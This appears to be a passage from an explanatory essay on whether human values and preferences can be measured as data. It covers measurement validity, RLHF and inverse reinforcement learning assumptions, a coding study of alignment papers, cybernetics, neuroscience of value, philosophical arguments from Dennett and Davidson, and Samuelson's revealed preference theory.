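# Whether human values and preferences can be measured as data

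## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Human values are the things people care about across many situations, such as survival, honesty and their children's welfare. Economists try to infer them from what people buy and which jobs they accept, psychologists from questionnaires, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) from behaviour and people's ratings of machine-written text. These methods all yield numbers, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether the numbers measure values in the way a thermometer measures temperature.

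Suppose two people disagree about whether human values can be measured. The first holds that human beings are complicated machines, and that an observer can measure what they value, such as self-preservation, just as she can measure their weight. The second objects that somebody had to decide that stepping back from a cliff edge counts as valuing one's life, when it might equally count as a fear of heights, and that this decision looks subjective. The first answers that choices are data, because anyone can record that the walker stepped back when he could have gone on to the edge.

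People who argue about measuring values are likely to talk past each other because they confuse three different claims. For a roofer named Maria, the descriptive claim is that she values staying alive. The measurement claim is that some procedure can show how much she values it, for example by finding out how much extra pay she demands to work without a harness. The normative claim is that her survival ought to be pursued, by her or by anyone else. The descriptive claim can be true without the measurement claim, since someone may care about an old friendship even if no procedure can capture how much. Measurement also doesn't establish the normative claim. A tobacco company may measure very precisely how much smokers want their next cigarette without showing that they ought to have it.

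So the argument that people are machines, if it is sound, supports the descriptive claim and gives some reason to hope that values can be measured. It supports the normative claim only with a further premise, such as that people ought to get what they want, and no measurement can establish that premise. The yardstick objection concerns measurement, so someone who raises it can still agree that Maria values her life.

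Measuring and judging are not fully separate, however. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on testing AI models for values, treats every claim that a measure is sound as also a claim about what matters. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish two kinds of dispute. When people share an understanding of a concept but disagree about how to turn it into numbers, the dispute is about modelling, though values enter there too. When they understand the concept itself differently, the dispute is about values, even if they conduct it in mathematics. For example, a better questionnaire will not settle a disagreement between two researchers about whether "valuing life" includes wanting more years in great pain.

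### Preferences, values and utility

A *preference* is a particular person's ranking of one option above another, as when Maria prefers tea to coffee. If an observer infers this from her choosing tea when coffee was also on offer, it is a *revealed preference*. If the observer relies on her answer to a question, it is a *stated preference*. One dispute is whether the preference itself is a pattern in what Maria picks or a state of her mind.

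A *value* is something a person cares about across many situations, and it helps explain their particular preferences. Honesty is one of Maria's values if it explains both why she hands back surplus change and why she refuses to pad an invoice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a critique of preference-based methods in AI, points out that preferences are only orderings and don't represent why someone holds them. Maria might prefer tea because she likes the taste, wants to sleep or is following her doctor's advice, and the ordering would be the same in each case.

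A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If Maria ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers could be 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 7 and 3, because only their order matters. An economist who knows only Maria's ranking cannot say that she likes tea twice as much as coffee. The economist needs more data or more assumptions to tell how strong Maria's preferences are, so writing down a utility function does not by itself show that preferences can be measured.

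### Constructs, instruments and the yardstick

Measurement specialists distinguish the *construct*, which is the thing they want to know about, from the *indicator*, which is what they record. Physical fitness is a construct, and a person's pulse after three minutes of climbing stairs is an indicator of it. The *instrument* is the procedure that produces the numbers, in this case the stair climb and the rule for scoring it. An instrument for measuring values might be a questionnaire, a choice task or a statistical analysis of wages.

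People easily mistake an indicator for the construct. Video platforms can count clicks and minutes watched, which are indicators, but their operators want to know whether users got anything out of the videos, which is the construct. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) reports that many critics consider clicks and watch time a poor measure of what users get out of the videos. People can keep watching late into the night and get little from it.

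*Reliability* is how consistently an instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms, then 64, then 73 within a minute is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach cite a more serious case, in which a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

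*Validity* is the degree to which an instrument captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Scales that always read three kilograms too high are reliable but inaccurate. Researchers collect several kinds of evidence for validity. They check whether the instrument covers the whole construct. *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), a paper on detecting values in written arguments, breaks the value "achievement" into being ambitious, successful, capable, intellectual and courageous, so a questionnaire about ambition alone would miss most of it. Researchers also check whether the results agree with other measures of the same construct, and whether they predict anything the instrument did not record.

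These terms allow a more exact statement of the yardstick objection. Jacobs and Wallach show that even a person's height involves choices. Does hair count? Do shoes? For someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. But once people have settled what they mean, the result is no longer up to them. Each reading is the true height plus an error,

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

and if the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches h. If the errors lean one way, more readings do not help. Both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, and averaging a million profiles would leave the exaggeration in place.

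Choosing a yardstick is therefore not enough to make a measurement subjective in any damaging sense, or height would be subjective too. The objection also needs a reason to think that values differ from height. One possible reason is that the height someone claims on a dating site can be checked with a tape measure, while a researcher who suspects people of overstating their honesty can only compare one indicator with another.

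### Two methods that depend on the answer

Much recent work on this question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Two of its methods show why the question matters in practice.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is, and a program learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal. A researcher might record a driver who slows down near schools and takes a longer route to avoid the motorway, then search for a reward function under which this driving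 would be best. The result is an estimate of how the driver trades time against safety, which an engineer can give to a self-driving car as its goal. This makes sense only if the estimate describes what the driver wants. If she takes the long route from habit, or because her map is out of date, the car will be given a goal that nobody has. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that many reward functions fit the same observations, so behaviour alone doesn't determine which one is correct.

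*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a language model in three stages, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Human raters compare two responses from the language model and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its responses score as highly as possible with the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference about the responses, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the verdicts of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. The second assumption can fail when raters are asked which response is more "helpful". One may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so their verdicts may differ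 because they answered different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions are probably good enough when one response is plainly better than the other, but they worry about ratings of qualities such as harm and political neutrality.

### What alignment researchers assume about values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what alignment researchers think values are. They started with four heavily cited papers, three with "human feedback" or "human preferences" in the title, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by number of citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, choosing one of two answers or "not applicable" for each question. They discussed some of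 their disagreements and left others unresolved.

| What the coders found | Share of papers | Raw agreement between coders | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors do not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.247 |
| The authors treat values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.269 |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.373 |
| The method maximises utility | 87% | 84.2% | 0.428 |

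By these figures, most researchers in the sample measured something they had not defined. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", which makes it less likely that the first row of the table is due to chance in the sampling. The other rows need more caution. A search that starts from the standard papers on human feedback will mostly find people who work with human feedback, so the 82% probably overstates how far alignment research as a whole equates values with preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues against this equation, traces it to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. The coding rules also define measurable values as ones that researchers can record as data with negligible loss of precision. The coders mostly inferred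 that researchers held this strong view from how they determined preferences, but a researcher can collect ratings while considering them only a rough guide.

There remains the odd pair of numbers in the second row. The coders gave the same answer to "are values measurable?" 88.8% of the time, yet their alpha, a standard index of agreement, is only 0.269 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two figures answer different questions. Raw agreement is simply how often the coders matched. Alpha, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it, compares their disagreement with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

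α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

In Krippendorff's example, two observers sort ten items into 0s and 1s and match on six, so they disagree 40% of the time. Together they recorded fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two judgements drawn at random from those twenty would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.44, or roughly 0.1, which means the 60% agreement is hardly better than chance.

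Chance agreement is even higher when nearly every item belongs in one category. Two coders who each answered "measurable" at random nine times in ten, without reading the papers, would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The actual coders agreed on 88.8%, a modest improvement. The published alpha implies that chance alone would produce disagreement on about 15% of the papers. The coders disagreed on 11.2%, only about a quarter less.

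Statisticians disagree about how to interpret such cases. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat the low score as a defect of the index. Their three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, nearly all of one type, and agreed 84.2% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a relative of alpha, was 0.042. Zec and colleagues recommend a different index, which gave 0.881 on the same data. Krippendorff takes the opposite view in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding*, arguing that data with little variation contain little information about whether the coders can tell the categories apart.

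The second view seems more useful for the 90% figure. If the 90% pools all the coders' answers, then both coders must have answered "measurable" for about 84% of the papers, which is still a large majority. But the coding cannot reliably identify the few papers whose authors think values are not measurable. The finding about definitions is weaker, since by the same arithmetic both coders saw no definition in about two-thirds of the papers. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. They do not claim to have built an objective survey, and they do not regard their coders as interchangeable.

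Writers who have asked directly whether values can be data hold roughly four views. The first is that values are physical states of a person, which science can measure like anything else about the body. The second is that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses, so a record of choices is a record of preferences. The third is that preferences are states of mind and choices are evidence of them, which an observer can interpret only by making assumptions about what the person believed. The fourth is that someone must first decide what counts as measuring a value, and because observation cannot settle that decision, the result is partly subjective.

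## The view that values are measurable states of a physical system

People who hold this view usually argue that human beings are physical systems, and that some physical systems steer towards particular states and correct themselves when disturbed. An observer can discover which states such a system steers towards by disturbing it and watching what it corrects. They argue that human beings can be studied in the same way, and that what they steer towards is what they value. Few scientists would dispute the argument up to this last step, which infers what a system cares about from what it steers towards.

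### Purpose as the correction of error

Talk of purpose once had a bad name in science, because a goal lies in the future and seems to cause what happens in the present. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to rescue the idea. Their essay grew out of war work in which, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow attempted to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They proposed that a system behaves purposefully, in the strict sense, when negative feedback controls what it does. If the system is in state x and its goal is state g, then the error

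e = g − x

affects its next movement, and the movement makes the error smaller. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in this sense, although every cause of its turning comes before the turn. A clock has none. Its maker had a purpose, but the hands are not heading for any final position.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people work the same way. Someone who decides to drink selects the goal, and the movement follows without her instructing each muscle. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects misses its target in the same way. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact".

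Their general definition is looser. It counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which they admit is vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor soon attacked the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observes in a note that their definition of behaviour, which covers any change of an object relative to its surroundings, applies even to a static object with other things moving around it, such as a lamp post when a bus goes past. Taylor's example doesn't affect the case of the torpedo, but it shows how heavily the general definition of purpose depends on the word "interpreted".

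The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby offered a way to do without the interpreter. *Design for a Brain* (1952) starts from stability. When someone turns up a thermostat, the room's temperature rises to the new setting, and when a draught cools the room, the heating restores the temperature. Ashby calls such behaviour goal-seeking, and he thinks the term requires no metaphysical assumptions. An animal's *essential variables* are the quantities closely tied to its survival. Di Paolo's lecture slides (2006) give body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples. Ashby defines an animal's behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within the limits its body can tolerate.

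Ashby's examples include blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it drops below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal's appetite grows. If it rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys excrete the surplus. An overheated body flushes and sweats, and a chilled one shivers. A person nearly unconscious from cold pulls their arms and legs against the trunk, exposing less skin to the air. Some corrections involve the outside world. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope may have to travel to a river and find a safe way down to it, but Ashby sees the same principle in both.

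An observer can measure what a system regulates by disturbing it. With a heating system, for example, the observer can open a window, then run a humidifier, and see which change the system opposes. According to an article on perceptual control theory in The Psychologist, an experimenter can likewise discover what a person is controlling by introducing various disturbances and recording the response.

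The method can distinguish between goals that produce similar behavior. Suppose a woman uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a dot that moves up and down in a separate column of the screen. She may be trying to keep the vertical gap between them small or the imaginary line between them horizontal, and her hand would move in much the same way in either case. To test which it is, the experimenter can move the columns further apart, so that a given gap tilts the line less. If she is controlling the tilt, she should now allow bigger gaps, and her tracking should get worse. If she is controlling the gap, her tracking should stay about as good as before, provided she can still see the gap clearly. However, the experimenter has to think of both possibilities before testing them, and a third might fit equally well.

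### Regulating something and valuing it

Ashby applied this idea to each part of a house and a car, arguing that each keeps some essential variable steadier. The roof keeps the skin dry, the windows and the fire even out the temperature, and the brakes limit the stress on the passengers' bones. On this account, much of civilised life looks like regulation. Ashby also called a pendulum "goal-seeking", because a pendulum pushed to the right develops a force to the left. Since nobody thinks a pendulum cares how it hangs, being goal-seeking in this sense doesn't show that a system values anything.

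A person's body can defend a state that the person does not value. During a fever, the body regulates its temperature around a higher level than usual, so a patient at 38 degrees may shiver until she reaches 39. The disturbance test would show that her body defends 39 degrees, yet she takes aspirin to lower her temperature because she values feeling well. Similarly, a hunger striker's falling blood sugar makes him hungry, but he refuses food for the sake of something he cares about more.

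People also value things they cannot regulate. A prisoner may long for his daughter to be happy but be unable to help when she is not. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient who wants to drink but whose hand fails to bring the glass to her mouth, so her purpose can't simply be the state her movements reach. Ashby raised a related difficulty when he asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He said the question was not easily answered and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

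Valuing seems to differ from regulating in the range of behavior it can explain. A thermostat corrects a single quantity in a fixed way. If Maria values staying alive, that explains why she wears a harness, reads the label on a medicine bottle and votes for a new hospital, and it would explain how she responded to a danger that neither she nor her ancestors had ever met. She can also be wrong about what she values. Values can still be part of nature, but a naturalist has to look for something more elaborate than a set point, and naturalists have looked in quite different places.

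### Values as patterns that help prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and that having them consists in nothing more. He thought it a mistake to look for values in a particular part of the person.

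Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that wants are real patterns and don't exist only in the observer's mind. He counts a pattern as real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. A chess player who says "she wants to save her queen" can predict a move without an enormous calculation about electrons or neurons. An observer who ignores the pattern misses something real, much as someone could list the position of every water molecule in a harbour without noticing the waves.

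On Dennett's account, values are measurable in a fairly ordinary sense, because some ascriptions of values predict behaviour better than others and anyone can check which do. Describing a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm adds very little, since its wiring diagram predicts everything it does just as well, but no such diagram is available for people. The account leaves some questions unanswered. If two ascriptions predicted Maria's behaviour equally well, Dennett would not suppose that there must be a hidden fact about which one was true. An observer who works out what Maria *ought* to want has also applied a standard of rationality before measuring anything.

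### Value signals in the brain

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded single cells in this region, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. The colour of squares on a screen showed the type of juice and their number showed the amount, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes. By varying the amounts, the experimenters could work out an exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

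They then asked which cells' activity followed these values. Some cells fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices offered. Others followed the value of whatever the monkey chose, so in the example above they would respond about equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. A third group responded only to which juice the monkey had chosen. The activity didn't depend on where the squares appeared or which way the monkey's eyes moved. This is roughly what we would expect if brains put different goods on a common scale.

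But the experimenters computed what each offer was worth from the monkeys' choices and then looked for cells whose activity matched, so the recordings can't independently check whether choices reveal values. Hayden and Niv (2021) go further in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They argue that an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, without computing how much anything is worth, and that an economist could still calculate an exchange rate from its choices. Many other things also rise and fall with value. A monkey that expects a large drink is probably more alert and more ready to lick, so a cell whose activity follows alertness will appear to follow value.

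Experiments that interfere with the cells bear on this more directly than recordings do. Ballesta and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric current into the region while monkeys chose. A weak current made the monkeys favour particular offers, as if those offers had gained in value, and a strong one made their choices more erratic. This shows that the region affects choice in monkeys, but not that it uses a single scale of value. By contrast, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a task that separates choosing from learning and found that the value signals in rats mainly informed learning from outcomes and did not directly drive choice. Differences in species and task may explain some of the conflict. Neuroscientists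 can predict a monkey's choice of juice from its cells fairly well, but nobody has measured a person's honesty or love of country from a recording, and it isn't clear that those would fall on the same scale as juice even if someone did.

### Reward as evidence about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, give reward signals a more modest role. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that job, but then I tried it" is reporting a mistaken belief about her own values, so her values must be distinct from her beliefs about them. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain's reward signals are the evidence from which people form these beliefs. A pleasant taste is evidence about one's values, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather.

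One example is a diner who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate, this time by ordinary inference without any new reward signal. Finally, he considers that he recoils from any insect near his mouth, so his disgust is weak evidence of what he values, and he reverses part of the earlier reduction.

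Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diner starts out thinking escamoles are equally likely to be good or bad by his own values. If he would feel disgust at 90% of bad foods and 10% of good ones, then disgust should make him 90% confident that escamoles are bad. But if he would also feel disgust at 80% of good foods that contain insects, the same feeling should make him only about 53% confident (0.45 ÷ 0.85).

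This account explains how a person can be wrong about what she values and find out, which is hard to explain under the other naturalist proposals. It also gives a reason not to infer values directly from a reward signal, since some of the signal's causes have nothing to do with values. Wentworth and Lorell use "values" to mean a high-level structure in the mind, for which stated preferences, revealed preferences and momentary pleasure are all imperfect proxies.

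The argument is weakest in its treatment of disgust. It treats the diner's liking for the taste as a clue to his values but his aversion to insects as a nuisance factor, though the aversion is just as real and probably steadier. Wentworth and Lorell say that he doesn't endorse the aversion on reflection. That is a reasonable thing for him to say, but it is his own judgment, and an observer with a complete recording of his reward signals would have to decide whether to accept it. The title's claim about the gap between "is" and "ought" is therefore somewhat too strong. Reward may help a person form beliefs about what he values from facts about his reactions, but it does not show that he ought to value it.

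### Definitions from learning theory and from evolution

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also starts from reward, and uses it to define human values. In reinforcement learning, the *reward* is what an agent receives now, and the *value* of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. An empty kitchen with a full refrigerator gives no reward but has a high value. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores these values at least partly in the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to each concept.

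He wants a definition of this kind because a bare ranking of options leaves out what goes on inside the person. Psychologists have given young children a choice of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and explained that a child gets the treats from the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. An observer who went by the pointing alone would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. In the brain, wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate processes, so an experimenter can suppress one without affecting the other.

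The feelings do at least behave as Sotala's definition requires. A value should change with the state of the body, and rats that normally dislike intensely salty water start to want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. A value should also spread from one situation to those that lead to it, and a person with a fear of snakes may come to dread the zoo and then any conversation that could end in an invitation there. This evidence doesn't show whether wanting or liking is the value. Sotala chooses liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion. The choice is sensible, but he calls it an intuition and a preliminary conjecture, and a brain scan could not have settled it.

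A forum essay, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines human values without depending on any one person's brain, as the evolved adaptations people have concerning which outcomes they prefer. These include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, as well as fairness and honesty. The definition is attractive because biologists can study such adaptations and explain why people have them. Evolved intuitions give firm answers to some questions, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but no answers to others, so they yield only a partial ordering that is compatible with a great many utility functions. The essay also concedes that much of the field currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

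Readers of the essay objected that evolved desires conflict with one another. People evolved ambition, the desire to dominate and loyalty to their own tribe, while concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The writer replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. This helps with disagreements between people, but loyalty to one's own group is very widely shared, so the definition seems to include it. The writer answered that people who reflect on a world of eight billion, some of them with nuclear weapons, would extend the tribe to the species. Perhaps they would, but then reflection, rather than an evolved adaptation, would determine what they value. The same problem arises with sugar and fat, which people evolved to like and which now make them ill. The writer accepts that evolutionary psychology can't settle whether to respect the craving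 or the wish to live longer, and falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

Learned values are a further difficulty. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) propose a framework for how culture shapes the values people acquire, and say that research has neglected the psychological mechanisms. If a woman values keeping the Sabbath, a definition in terms of evolved adaptations can explain why she was able to learn that value, but it doesn't seem to cover the value itself.

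Even a complete evolutionary explanation would also be limited in what it could establish. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, accepts that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value, and uses this to argue against those who believe that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes. They could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped these truths, but Street thinks this fails as science. An evolutionary account may thus explain very well why people love their children without showing that it is correct to do so. The essay is consistent with this, since it aims to describe moral intuitions and leaves aside whether they are right.

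### The argument that wanting is not a natural property

All of these proposals assume that wanting something is a natural state of some kind. A contributor to the forum LessWrong denies this in *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality*. The argument is short:

1. If Maria wants to eat an apple, then, other things being equal, she ought to eat one.
2. Suppose that wanting to eat an apple just is being in a certain physical state, say brain state ABC.
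3. Then anyone in brain state ABC ought, other things being equal, to eat an apple.
4. But no claim of that form is plausible. Being in a physical state does not by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything.

So the supposition in step 2 must be false. The same reasoning applies if we replace "brain state ABC" with the state of a computer program.

The reasoning is valid if "ought" means the same thing throughout, but a commenter on the post distinguished two meanings. Maria *rationally* ought to do whatever best serves the goals she has, while what she *morally* ought to do depends on which goals she should have. Under the rational meaning, step 1 is nearly a truism, but step 4 looks false, because it is an ordinary fact about the world that reaching for the fruit bowl will get Maria an apple. Under the moral meaning, step 4 is plausible but step 1 is not, because a man who wants to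 poison his rival has no obligation to do it, not even a slight one that other considerations outweigh. No single meaning seems to make both steps true.

The contributor replied that the post was about rationality all along, and defended step 1 by saying that without it "I don't see how motivation can get off the ground". But the belief/desire theory, a common theory of motivation, explains motivation without using "ought". *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* describes the theory as holding that a person can be motivated to do something only by a desire combined with a belief that doing it will secure what she desires. The theory has its own problems, since people get out of bed on mornings when they would say that they don't want to, but that example shows motivation without an obvious want and doesn't support step 1.

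The argument has a better defence. Someone who wants an apple, knows that there is one in front of her and has no reason to leave it seems to be making a mistake if she doesn't take it. The statement "Taking it would serve her goal" describes her situation but not the apparent mistake. A naturalist who thinks that "ought" can be analysed has to produce a natural property that fits. Hambly (2022) sets out what such an analysis would look like. Just as someone is an aunt if and only if she is a parent's sister or the wife of a parent's sibling, something would fall under "ought" if and only if it had natural property N. "Best serves the agent's goals" is one candidate for N. Yet a smoker can agree that lighting up best serves his current goal and still wonder whether he ought to, which suggests that this candidate leaves something out. Nobody has found an N that satisfies most philosophers.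 That gives step 4 some support, but only from a lack of success so far, and the contributor's other support for it is weak. The contributor goes from a rock to a virus, a bacterium, a horseshoe crab and finally a human being, and finds at each stage that greater complexity adds no "ought". But one could also build up a bucketful of water one molecule at a time and never notice when it became wet.

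### Temperature, and measuring a want

Naturalists have a standard reply to claims that an identity is implausible, and one appears in the discussion of the post. For a gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of its molecules' motion. In the simplest case,

average kinetic energy = (3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Nothing in the phrase "molecules moving at such and such an average speed" suggests heat or cold, and the match with everyday ideas isn't exact either. The commenter points out that a gas with a higher temperature, by this definition, may feel colder than another with a lower one. Before physicists sorted these matters out, object A might feel hotter than object B, and yet B would warm a third object that A cooled. Physicists accepted the definition because it accounted for so much, and they corrected everyday usage where the two diverged. If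 the same happens with wanting, step 3 may come to look less strange than it does now.

The contributor answers that wanting is more like pain. Water might have looked different and still been water, but a pain that didn't hurt would not be a pain. In the same way, we recognise people as rational directly, before any science of the brain. A commenter asked whether this meant two people could have physically identical brains although only one of them wanted an apple. The contributor called the comparison a good one and said that natural science can see people only as beings like the one who doesn't want the apple. Most naturalists would take that as a reason to reject the argument. The comparison with temperature shows that an identity can be true even if it sounds odd, but it doesn't help explain why anyone should act on a value, because temperature raises no such question.

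Much of this dispute doesn't have to be resolved to decide whether values can be measured. Even if the argument succeeds and Maria's wanting an apple is not identical to any physical state, physical evidence could still show that she wants one. Similarly, a promise gives the person who made it a reason to keep it, but a witness can report that Maria promised to mend the roof without judging whether she ought to do it. The argument would threaten measurement only if it also showed that physical evidence can't even indicate what someone wants.

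### Davidson on interpreting behaviour

The philosopher Donald Davidson comes closer to showing that. The contributor turned to his work after a commenter suggested that when Bob says "I want to eat an apple", which is a physical event, a listener learns something about what he wants. The contributor replied that this is true only if the listener already assumes Bob is rational, because otherwise the listener could not treat the noises as English, or as sincere.

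In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and related essays, Davidson starts from the fact that behaviour results from beliefs and wants together. A woman who picks and eats an apple may want an apple and believe that this is one. She may instead want a pear and have mistaken the apple for one, or want only to be healthy and think that any fruit will do. An observer needs to know what she believes to find out what she wants, and vice versa. Davidson addresses this circularity with the *principle of charity*, under which the observer assumes that she is right about most ordinary things and that her beliefs and wants are reasonably consistent. On that assumption, she probably recognised the apple and wanted either an apple or something she expected from eating one.

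For Davidson, an observer must interpret people charitably, as mostly reasonable, in order to attribute beliefs and wants to them. If he credited a person with mostly absurd beliefs and unrelated wants, he would have no reason to think that the person had beliefs and wants at all. So anyone who measures wants applies a standard of what it makes sense to think and do, and physics contains no such standard. Dennett's observer applies much the same standard when he works out what a system ought to want.

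Davidson treats wants as part of the physical world. In *Mental Events* (1970) he argues that every mental event is a physical event, and denies only that strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. The same essay compares ascribing attitudes with measuring length. Assigning lengths to things requires that they obey certain rules, for example that if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Davidson says that beliefs and wants can likewise be assigned only within a theory of how the person's beliefs, wants and decisions fit together.

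The comparison helps the naturalist, because if measuring length also presupposes a set of rules, then presupposing rationality doesn't by itself make the measurement of wants subjective. But people obey the rules of rationality only roughly, far less closely than rods obey the rules for length. When Maria's choices form a circle, an observer has to decide whether she is inconsistent, has changed her mind or sees a difference between the options that he has missed, and he can't do so from the rules alone.

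## The view that preferences are patterns in choice

Many economists think they can measure a person's preferences without interpreting what is in her mind. On their view, Maria prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when she could have had coffee, and there is nothing further to find out. An economist records what she picks and what else she could have had, then checks whether any ranking of the options fits all her choices.

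### What Samuelson wanted to remove

Nineteenth-century economists explained what people buy by its utility, which they understood as an amount of satisfaction. Nobody knew how to measure these amounts, and by the 1930s leading theorists had dropped them and kept only the order in which a consumer ranks bundles of goods. They still assumed that the fewer pears someone has, the more apples she will want in return for giving up another pear.

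Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, objected to this assumption in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). He asked why anyone should believe it, except that it leads to plausible predictions about demand. An economist who believes it for that reason and then uses it to explain demand is arguing in a circle. One who believes it on other grounds, such as introspection, relies on evidence that many people would not accept. Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

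Samuelson started from the demand function, which gives the amount of each good that a consumer buys at given prices and income, and added a condition that her purchases must not contradict one another. Vredenburgh (2023) notes in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* that readers commonly think he wanted to remove psychology from the study of demand altogether. Moscati (2019) disputes this in *Not a behaviorist*, because from about mid-1938 Samuelson supported a theory that kept utility as a ranking. So the view that preferences are only patterns in choice may come more from Samuelson's readers than from him, but the mathematics is the same either way.

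### Two rules for consistent purchases

Economists now call Samuelson's condition the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Write a bundle of two goods as x = (x₁, x₂) and their prices as p = (p₁, p₂), so that the bundle costs p·x = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂. Suppose a buyer takes x at prices p. If another bundle y would have cost no more, so that

p·x ≥ p·y,

then x is *directly revealed preferred* to y. The weak axiom forbids y from also being directly revealed preferred to x. So if the buyer takes y at some other prices q, then x must have been too expensive for him at the time:

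q·x > q·y.

Suppose that on Monday rice costs €1 a kilo and beans cost €2, and a buyer takes 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans, the bundle (1, 4). On Tuesday the prices are swapped and he takes (4, 1), so on both days he buys more of the more expensive food. He spends €9 each day, when the other bundle would have cost €6. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which breaks the rule.

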